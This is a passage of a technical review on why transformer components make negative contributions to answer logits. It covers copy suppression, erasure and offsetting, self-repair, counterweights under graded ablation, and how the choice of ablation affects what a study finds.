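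Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two predictions at every position of 30 samples and compared L0H2's share of the logit difference with that of the erasing heads, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on L0H2. As expected, the two shares were negatively correlated (−0.70), and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's share on average. This isn't independent evidence of erasure, because vectors that point in opposite directions will usually have opposite projections. But it does show how misleading the signs are, because the six heads' contribution is negative whenever L0H2's output happens to favour the top prediction and positive whenever it favours the runner-up. The signs therefore don't show a preference for either answer.

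Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which attribution goes wrong. They picked tokens that L0H2's output happens to favour and wrote texts that make the model predict them. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07. The others made it predict "State" after "Michigan", a double underscore in Python code, and "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist". L0H2 had a large positive attribution in each case. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times per prompt, its attribution hardly changed, while the attributions of four other heads that had ranked highest on these prompts changed greatly under the same replacement.

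So L0H2 was not using the cupboard to predict "bottom". Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head makes no direct contribution to these predictions, but the replacement test alone can't establish that. A head that writes the same vector on every text could still raise "bottom" over "top" every time, as a bias term does. Later heads usually remove most of what L0H2 writes, which is a stronger reason to doubt its contribution.

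This was an early result about one head in one small model, with prompts chosen to expose the problem. Later work suggests that cancellation between layers is common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found an average cosine of about −0.2 between the updates of adjacent layers in several open-weight models, with the reversal mostly in the next layer. Chen and colleagues found that the first layer of GPT-2 small also receives credit that has little to do with context. Its components ranked high among the contributors whether or not a sentence contained a repeated name, whereas the known circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the repeat. Such a comparison can reveal a constant contribution even when nothing erases it. However, it needs a control prompt that removes the task and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged,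 and some tasks have no such prompt.

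## When does a negative contribution come from real suppression of an answer?

A negative contribution comes from suppression when a component lowers the score of one particular token in response to that token, and the score recovers when the component is removed. The best-documented case is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads on the John and Mary sentence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on ordinary text and found that it mainly suppresses repetition of earlier words.

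### How head 10.7 lowers a copied word

Copy suppression has three steps. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 detects this prediction at the last token and attends back to the earlier "love". The head's output then lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues first tested the last two steps on the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. To test what the head attends to, they gave it the unembedding vector of one token, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's attention score was highest for that same token. The match was much weaker when they supplied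 the token as an input word instead of a prediction, so the head doesn't simply attend to words similar to the current one.

The head behaves much the same way on real text. In 78% of cases where it gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most. Sometimes the head lowers a closely related token even more, such as "prison" after "prisons".

To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. At each position they kept only what the head writes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts, and only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. The share explained is

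1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect removed)

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities move from those of the intact model. The result was 76.9%.

That figure depends on the measure. The same procedure preserves 82% of the head's net effect on loss, but only 45% when changes are counted by size regardless of direction. Parts of the procedure also preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11, so a high score is less distinctive than it seems. When McDougall and colleagues let the head's attention depend only on how strongly the stream pointed towards each token's unembedding vector, the share explained fell to 25%. They raised it to 61% by including related words and fitting an adjustment for every token. So we understand fairly well what the head writes, but only partly why it attends where it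 does.

### Harmful on one task, useful on ordinary text

In the John and Mary sentence, head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have copied it, even though "Mary" is the right answer. Every sentence in the task has this form, so copy suppression always counts as a mistake on this task.

Ordinary text includes many cases where copying is wrong. On OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, replacing the head's output with its average raised the model's loss, mostly through the head's direct path to the logits. The increase was less than 0.015 on a loss of about 3.03, but replacing a harmful head's output should have lowered the loss. About half of the head's benefit came from 5% of the predictions, and in a sample of these, 80% were cases of copy suppression.

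The head still hurts almost as many individual predictions as it helps. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 hurt more than half of predictions, though both help on average.

A head can lower a model's average loss by suppressing a word that is usually the right answer. Suppose the earlier layers give a copied word a probability of 95% and an alternative 5%, but the copied word is right only 80% of the time. The average loss is then −0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05, or 0.64. If a head lowers the copied word's logit by 1.5, the word's probability falls to 81% and the average loss falls to 0.50.

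The calibration results fit this account. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues also write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but they must mean overconfident. They caution that better calibration may be a side effect, and that the reason a head forms in training may differ from the reason it is useful later.

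This evidence counts strongly against Florencio and Barton's suggestion that the late negative heads introduce confusion. Their other suggestion, overfitting, is harder to rule out with OpenWebText, because overfitting would also lower the loss on text like the training data. But the head applies one rule to most of the vocabulary, so it is unlikely to have memorised particular passages. It also opposed repetition in sequences of random tokens more strongly than any other head in the model, and similar heads exist in GPT-2 Medium and, with a weaker effect, in Pythia models.

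Heads with similar attention patterns can play different roles in different models. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy-suppressing heads in small models that sort lists. These heads run in parallel with the copying heads, so they can't respond to their output. The suppressing heads slightly increase the model's confidence, whereas head 10.7 reduces it.

### What counts as suppression

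A component can reduce support for the right answer without suppressing it. The table shows three components' contributions to the logits of the right token and one wrong token.

| What the component does | Adds to the right token | Adds to the wrong token | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes against the right token | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| promotes the wrong token | 0 | +2 | −2 |
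| promotes the right token less than in a comparison run, where it adds 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Only the first component suppresses the right token. The second has the same share of the logit difference but doesn't change the right token's logit. The third still has a positive share, but it is smaller than in the comparison run, and substituting the component's output from that run would raise the logit difference by 2.

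A negative contribution should therefore meet three criteria before anyone calls it suppression.

1. The component lowers the token's own logit, relative to the average token in the vocabulary.
2. The effect follows the token. If the prompt changes so that the model predicts or must avoid a different token, the component lowers that one instead.
3. Removing the component's response raises the token's score in the full model, and raises the scores of comparable tokens much less.

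Attribution can test the first criterion, and the second if it covers suitable pairs of prompts. The third needs an intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives a good example from a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. Some heads specialise in one row, column or box and lower the scores of digits already present there. Replacing the output of three such heads with its average over 1,280 held-out puzzles made illegal digits more plausible in the head's own area, but the model still followed the constraints in other areas of the same kind.

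A component can meet the criteria for suppression without harming the model's prediction. If it lowers the logit of a wrong token, it is suppressing that token, but its contribution to the logit difference is positive. A component can also meet the criteria without erasing the information it suppresses. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept can still be recovered from a model's activations when the prompt tells the model to suppress it. The concept was less recoverable than one the prompt simply mentioned, but far more recoverable than one that was absent.

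### Answers already given

Lists are a natural test of the second criterion because an answer that is right at one step becomes wrong at the next. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed the cases where all three answers were correct.

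From the middle layers on, the MLP blocks promote all three answers at every step, including those the model has already given. Starting at layer 28 of 32, the attention output has a negative logit for the first answer at the second step, and for the first two answers at the third. The MLP blocks also start to lower these answers at the same depth. The effect therefore depends on whether the model has already given an answer, which a fixed bias against certain words wouldn't explain.

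Yan and Jia also added noise to the previous answers and then restored the clean outputs of attention or MLP blocks, which raised the probability of the correct next answer by about 0.55 at the peak. This shows that the model uses the previous answers, but they help it recall new ones as well as avoid repeats. In another test, they blocked attention from the last token to the previous answers and measured what the MLP blocks then wrote. The most direct test of suppression would be to remove only the late negative part of the attention output and see whether the model repeats itself.

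### Forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied prompts that tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use the word that would naturally be its answer. For example, the model must name the capital of France without using "Paris". Rana sampled 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

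Rana compared successes and failures among the prompts with the highest baseline probabilities, using direct attribution to the forbidden word's logit. In layer 27, the last layer, attention contributed −1.2 in successes and −0.8 in failures, while the MLP block contributed +9.7 in successes and +12.4 in failures. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. So attention lowers the forbidden word's logit, but most of the difference between successes and failures in this layer comes from the MLP block, which raises that logit less in successes. These figures don't measure the effects on competing words' logits.

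For 250 prompts, Rana then patched the last token's residual-stream state from a run without the instruction into the run with the instruction. Patching after layer 27, the last layer, raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in successes and lowered it by between 0.11 and 0.14 in failures. Rana interprets these opposite effects as causal evidence that the late layers carry the difference between compliance and violation. But a patch after the last layer reproduces the output of the run without the instruction, so these numbers only measure how much the instruction changed the word's probability.

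Much of the drop in failures also comes from how the prompts were selected. The sample covers all levels of baseline probability about equally, and a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is the model's top answer despite the instruction. A word that starts at a probability of 0.1 will usually become the top answer only if its probability rises. In failures where the word started at 0.8 or above, the instruction lowered its probability by 0.19 on average.

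The patches just before the end are more informative. After layer 25, the same patch raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 in successes, far less than 0.38, so layers 26 and 27 must have reapplied most of the suppression to a state the instruction had never affected. Only their attention blocks could have brought in the instruction's effect. This is causal evidence that the last two layers act against the forbidden word, although its probability could also have fallen because they promoted another answer. The effect seems to be spread across blocks, since patching a single layer's attention output changed the probability by no more than 0.10.

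Rana did not test individual heads. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested them in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has over 1,000. Most had almost no effect on a forbidden word's logit, but a few raised or lowered it by up to 4. Rana's layer totals may therefore combine heads with opposite effects.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) conclude that models that miscount letters often compute the right answer, but a few late components then suppress it. When asked questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution", Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored close to the 33% accuracy of guessing. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states, could read the count from the word's final token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers.

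Most of the evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues tracked the probability of its wrong answer minus that of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP block widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention block by 9 and the last MLP block by 8.

The gap between the probabilities of a wrong answer and the correct one also widens when a component only promotes the wrong answer. Suppose "1", "2" and "3" have equal logits and the correct count is 2. A block that adds 2 to the logit of "1" raises its probability from 33% to 79% and lowers the probability of "2" from 33% to 11%. The gap grows from 0 to 68 percentage points, although the block left the logit of "2" unchanged.

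This is a realistic alternative, because Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost regardless of the word. The same late push towards "1" would favor the correct answer whenever the letter occurs once, but an analysis of wrong answers excludes those cases. The probes don't show which explanation is right either, since a probe can detect a count that the model never turns into an answer.

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, and found a recovery of about −0.10 to −0.15 for head 4 of layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B. Patching is an intervention, and a constant preference could not have produced this result. But they describe the head as part of the final layer, and the model has 36 layers, so the finding can't confirm the logit-lens result for the last attention block. The measure also compares the correct count with other counts, so it doesn't show whether the head lowers the correct count or raises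 the others. Removing the late blocks and checking whether the model starts to count correctly would be a much better test. So far, the results support a late bias towards default answers more than suppression of the correct count.

### Negation: lowering the old answer or building a new one

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by promoting animals and then suppressing amphibians. It could also form a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes animals such as mammals. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 648 pairs of prompts with and without negation.

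Zhou and colleagues first found a negative contribution that isn't suppression. Llama's output favoured the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts, although adding the negation shifted it in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs. They then restricted the last token's attention, from a chosen layer onwards, to itself and the first token of the prompt, so it could no longer receive information from the other tokens. This raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These are the best results over all starting layers, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

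The ablation shows that some attention blocks make the right answer less likely. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to heads that promote a familiar association, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". They place these heads in the later layers, but in their test on Llama, disabling a few layers at a time improved accuracy most around layer 17 of 32 and hardly changed it near the end.

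To compare the two mechanisms, they applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model judge the ten tokens promoted most and the ten lowered most in each. In over 80% of examples, at least one promoted token fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In over 30%, at least one lowered token was related to the phrase itself. Both counts peaked at layer 14, close to where disabling attention did the most damage.

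Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction is the main mechanism. They may be right, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than are related to "Asia", so a promoted token is more likely to count by chance than a lowered one. The ablation at layer 14 shows that these attention blocks matter for negation, but it doesn't separate the effect of what they promote from the effect of what they lower.

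Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, come closer to separating them. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and the models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had answered correctly without the negation. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues traced successful changes of answer to attention heads that retrieve the old answer less and MLP neurons that promote an alternative such as "Paris". Resetting these heads and neurons to their values from the question without the negation moved the model's preference towards the old answer more than doing the same to matched random components.

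The effect described as suppression of the original answer is mostly withdrawn support, as in the third row of the table above. In successful cases, the attention of head 13 in layer 31 to the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. In failures, it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Reduced attention to these words can make "Madrid" less likely even if the head writes nothing against it.

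In the failures, removing what the selected heads retrieved from those words reduced repetition of the original answer from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the neurons' response to the negation, which promotes an alternative, reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. Promoting an alternative was much more effective, at least with interventions of these strengths. But the neurons tend to promote the same candidates within a category whatever the original answer was, and repetition is especially common when the original answer is the one they promote most.

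### Harmful copying before suppression in training

The John and Mary task shows both harmful promotion and useful suppression, at different stages of training. *Copying Before Suppression* attributes the Pythia models' early preference for the repeated name partly to heads that copy it. The experimenters selected 21 of the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model and replaced their outputs at the last token with averages from prompts without a repeated name, which improved the logit difference by 0.80. On separate prompts, replacing the selected heads improved it by 1.09, while none of 200 matched sets of other heads improved it by more than 0.06.

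Another intervention replaced only the information that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with information from a different name. The repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3. The harmful effect therefore depends on which name the heads read, but it comes from promoting the wrong name, so the heads contribute negatively to the logit difference without suppressing anything.

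Suppression of the repeated name appears later in training, and it contributes positively to the logit difference. At the model's worst point, head 8.9 puts less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and barely affects that name's logit. By the end of training, it puts 93% of its attention there and contributes −6.2 to the logit of whichever name is repeated. Replacing the head's output at that stage with its average reduces the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13.

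The experimenters also copied the mature head's parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the improvement over the rest of training. The same change produced 68% of the improvement in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model.

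## When does a negative contribution only offset what earlier layers wrote?

A negative contribution is an offset to the extent that it responds to an earlier component's output and disappears when that output is removed. In a simple example from Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an early component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. Attribution credits the early component with x, but removing that component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

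The table sets x to 1 and compares this with a later component that adds −0.7 whatever the early component does.

| | Later component responds | Later component adds a fixed −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the early component | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of the later component | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Change in the logit without the later component | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Change in the logit without the early component | −0.3 | −1 |

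Removing the early component is the only way to distinguish the two cases. It also rules out a coincidence that Rushing and Nanda mention, in which something further upstream triggers both contributions. The contributions would then vary together across prompts, but the −0.7 would remain after the early component is removed.

Offsetting overlaps with suppression. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small does both, lowering a word's logit because earlier heads have raised it. The Sudoku heads suppress digits based on what is already on the board, whether or not an earlier layer has promoted them. An offset also need not target a particular word, as with the erasing heads in the four-layer model.

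### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that attribution and ablation often disagree in this way in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention and MLP block, they measured the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction, then replaced the block's output with its output on other prompts. For most blocks and prompts, the logit fell by less than the block's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, because the ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the block.

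McGrath and colleagues traced this to two responses. When they ablated the attention block of layer 18, for example, the attention block of layer 20 contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less.

Their toy model separates the two. Let x be the early component's contribution, u its normal value and f the later component's contribution.

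- Offsetting: f = −x.
- Taking over: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Setting x to 0 doesn't change the total x + f in either case. The total stays at 0 for offsetting and at u for taking over. The ablation therefore suggests that the early component is irrelevant, although in the taking-over case it provides the whole answer in the normal run.

After ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations in early layers, most of the response came from later attention blocks, whereas after ablations in layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP blocks subtracting less. The response was also most regular at layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of its variation. So at least on factual prompts, much of what the late MLP blocks subtract seems to offset earlier attention.

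Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues also ruled out this explanation, because they found backup behaviour in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout.

### Repair by normalisation and by single neurons

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole blocks, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later heads of several model families, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the removed head's contribution, so removing a head that favoured the right token made that token more likely.

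Part of this repair doesn't come from any later component. Removing a head tends to shorten the final state, so the final normalisation divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution, although nothing offset the head in the normal run.

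On average, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where heads contributed most. The figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda capped the ratios, which were often extreme, at 0 and 100%.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to single neurons. In one test on Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP block and found the neuron that repaired the most on each token. That neuron usually had a negative contribution in the normal run and a less negative one after the ablation. They call this *anti-erasure*, because removing the head also removes the erasure of what it wrote. The MLP block as a whole usually made a large positive contribution on the same tokens, so a block with a positive total can still contain neurons that offset what earlier layers wrote.

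A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron out of 11,008 often made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution. But choosing the largest of thousands of changes exaggerates the role of these neurons. Rushing and Nanda estimated that about 40% of the neurons in a model's last MLP block change slightly, with effects that mostly cancel. The repairing neurons also differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

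### Opposition between adjacent layers

Offsetting also occurs between whole layers in undisturbed models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a 2025 conference paper revised in 2026, found the opposition between adjacent layers described earlier in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). The cosine averaged about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs.

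These cosines are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never have a cosine below −0.1. Real layers write in some directions more than others, but a typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from the value expected for independently drawn real updates.

The models learn this behaviour during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training. By 21%, opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread. Most of the opposition seems to come from the MLP blocks, since their outputs point against those of both the preceding attention block and the preceding MLP block.

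To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers scaled the previous layer's update in the layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition to the update increased nearly linearly with the update's size. When they removed the update completely, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in its direction instead, which would appear as self-repair in an ablation study.

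If two adjacent updates have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first overall. But the cancellation is uneven across directions. The researchers calculated how a layer would respond to a small change in each direction of its input, and examined the fifty directions in which the previous update was largest. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change completely, and around +0.5, which increases it by half. These directions covered just over 15% of the update's variance, so the result leaves most of the update unexplained.

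The researchers suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might use the context to remove the wrong ones. This would fit the finding that opposition was more frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and that it increased with the length of the preceding text. But the researchers did not test the proposal directly, and a layer might also remove information that the model no longer needs.

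This mechanism alone does not explain negative contributions in late layers. It is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2, so it can't account for the negative contributions of attention layers 10 and 11 in GPT-2 small. Opposite updates also don't necessarily have opposite effects on the answer, since they may cancel in directions that the readout ignores while the later update raises the right answer's logit.

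### Ablation as a dose

Removing a component shows the response at only one strength of its signal. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually. They gave four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one detail, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

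Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. They replaced the activation with

m + λ(a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

At each dose, they measured how much a later unit (a neuron or a direction in an attention or MLP output) supported the right answer. To do this, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had also changed by the same dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. They call this amount E. It is negative if the unit opposes the right answer. Over doses from −1 to 1, they propose that

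E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the unit's contribution when the core doesn't distinguish the statements, and γ is how strongly the contribution follows the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay.

Consider an invented counterweight with own = −0.2 and γ = −0.6.

| Dose λ | What the core signals | Counterweight's contribution E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the right answer, as normal | −0.8 |
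| 0 | neither answer | −0.2 |
| −1 | the wrong answer | +0.4 |

The counterweight opposes the core throughout, even though it appears to change from opposing the right answer to supporting it. At a dose of −1, the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so opposing the core favours the right one. The sign changes at λ = −1/3.

An experimenter who compared only the normal run with λ = 0 would see the contribution rise by 0.6 and might conclude that the unit had taken over part of the core's work. A unit that stayed at −0.8 until the core became weak and then jumped to −0.2 would give the same two readings. Intermediate doses can distinguish a jump from a gradual change.

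### How well the dose law holds

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Counterweights may not outnumber relays in these models generally, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose output weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "false".

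They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a unit's range. Because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, this result shows that the response is smooth and roughly straight, but it doesn't establish a linear law. A curve through the same three points predicted the test results better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response usually flattened, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines.

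A model's weights partly predict the size of the slope γ. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the direction a core neuron writes matches the directions a later unit reads. This measure ranked the units by the size of γ fairly well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts the size of a unit's normal contribution about as well as it predicts the size of γ.

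The strongest counterweights were in the last few layers of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and about three quarters of the way through Llama. They are direct evidence of offsetting late in the model, unlike the opposition between adjacent layers. The base versions of the four models responded similarly, so chat training did not create the counterweights. But all this evidence comes from one kind of question and a single answer token.

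### How much of a negative contribution is an offset?

A negative contribution in the normal run is own + γ, so only the part from γ offsets the core. Two neurons in Gemma illustrate the difference.

| Gemma neuron | own | γ | Normal contribution | Share that follows the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7088 in layer 38 | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.848 | 77% |
| 10085 in layer 39 | −0.398 | −0.047 | −0.445 | 11% |

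Both neurons oppose the right answer, and both are counterweights. But if the core stopped distinguishing the statements, the first would lose most of its negative contribution and the second would keep nearly all of it. Across the 47 units with a clear enough normal contribution, the median share lost was 39%. This may understate how common offsetting is, because the core carries only about half of the model's effect on the verdict, and the rest of a negative contribution could be a response to other components, which the experiment did not change.

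A counterweight can also contribute positively. One attention direction in Mistral has an own value of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it contributes about +0.22 in the normal run and more when the core weakens. A negative sign is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for offsetting.

The same is true in GPT-2 small, where Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. The seven heads that followed the law were all counterweights, including 10.0, another name mover, which normally supports the right answer. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next steepest.

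The response of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, did not fit a straight line at first. The head seems to receive much of the core's influence through 10.7, which was also changing. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the core, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled, so 10.7 had been masking part of that response.

These results suggest that much of layer 10's negative contribution offsets what layer 9 wrote. Wang and colleagues' ablation also supports this, because head 10.7 began to favour the right name once they removed the name movers.

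### Why the type of ablation matters

Zero, mean and resampling ablations all replace an activation with another value, and each value corresponds to some dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on one statement and 2 on its partner. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of (v − 4)/2 on the first statement. The same value gives a dose of the opposite sign on the partner, because the normal activation there is 2 and the reversed activation is 6.

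For simplicity, let −0.2 − 0.6λ be the invented counterweight's direct contribution to the right answer on each statement separately.

| Ablation of the core neuron | New activation | Dose on the first statement | Contribution, first statement | Contribution, partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | unchanged | 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| zero | 0 | −2 | +1.00 | −1.40 | −0.20 |
| mean of a dataset | 3.5 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
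| resampling, similar prompt | 5.5 | 0.75 | −0.65 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| resampling, opposite prompt | 2.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.65 | −0.20 |

On the first statement alone, zero ablation makes the counterweight look like a strong backup, mean ablation makes it look almost inactive, and resampling gives either sign depending on the prompt that supplies the new value. Averaged over both statements, however, the result is −0.20 with all three methods. Ahmad and colleagues derive the general result that a replacement value shared by both statements can, on average, remove the counterweight's response to the core but can't reverse it.

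So if the response is linear, the choice of ablation matters for individual prompts and for datasets with more of one kind of prompt than the other. It can also matter for balanced averages, because real responses flatten at large doses. Even mean ablation often produces such doses. In GPT-2 small, replacing head 9.6 with its mean gave a dose outside −1 to 1 on 40% of the pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. The dose is large whenever the two prompts in a pair produce similar activations, because even a small shift is then large relative to the difference between them.

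Ablation can also change the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it contributed most. The final divisor fell on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared block ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the change. This gives only modest support to the idea that later components respond to particular signals, because the model isn't a standard language transformer.

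### Does self-repair have a single mechanism?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation reveals opposition that was already present in the normal run and does not activate anything new. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because the same ablation varies in strength from prompt to prompt.

Normalisation still plays a separate role. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it explains at most 4.5% of the change in the three strongest counterweights they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. However, the two figures measure different things and come from different interventions. Swapping in the partner's signal doesn't shorten the state the way deleting a component usually does, and Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate doesn't apply to deletions.

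A roughly linear response is also limited evidence for a shared mechanism, because most smooth functions look nearly linear over a short enough range. The law describes how a unit's contribution changes with the core, but attention heads and MLP neurons could produce the same slope through different mechanisms.

Backup heads are a harder case, because they often contribute little until other heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested the eight documented backup heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

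A standing counterweight can look like a component that switches on only when the model needs it. A head with an own value of 0.5 and a slope γ of −0.5 contributes nothing in the normal run and 0.5 when the core is neutral. One Mistral neuron is close to this pattern, with an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. A contribution of zero in the normal run therefore doesn't show that a component is unresponsive. However, Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out that some components have no slope until an ablation activates them.

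Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads might do the same thing because each layer may reduce whatever error remains in the model's provisional answer. If an earlier head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is missing would persist, and a later head could respond to it. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the state that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. But the same explanation predicts repair of other kinds of head, and the researchers saw little sign of it in heads that attend to the previous token.

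More recent evidence suggests that repair happens in at least two ways. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Copy suppression almost disappeared, while the backup heads contributed more. In a second test, it left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again subtracted less, as they would if they were offsetting that contribution. The backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly, so their increase after full removal must depend on something other than this direct input.

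## Is information carried forward unchanged, or do later layers write it again?

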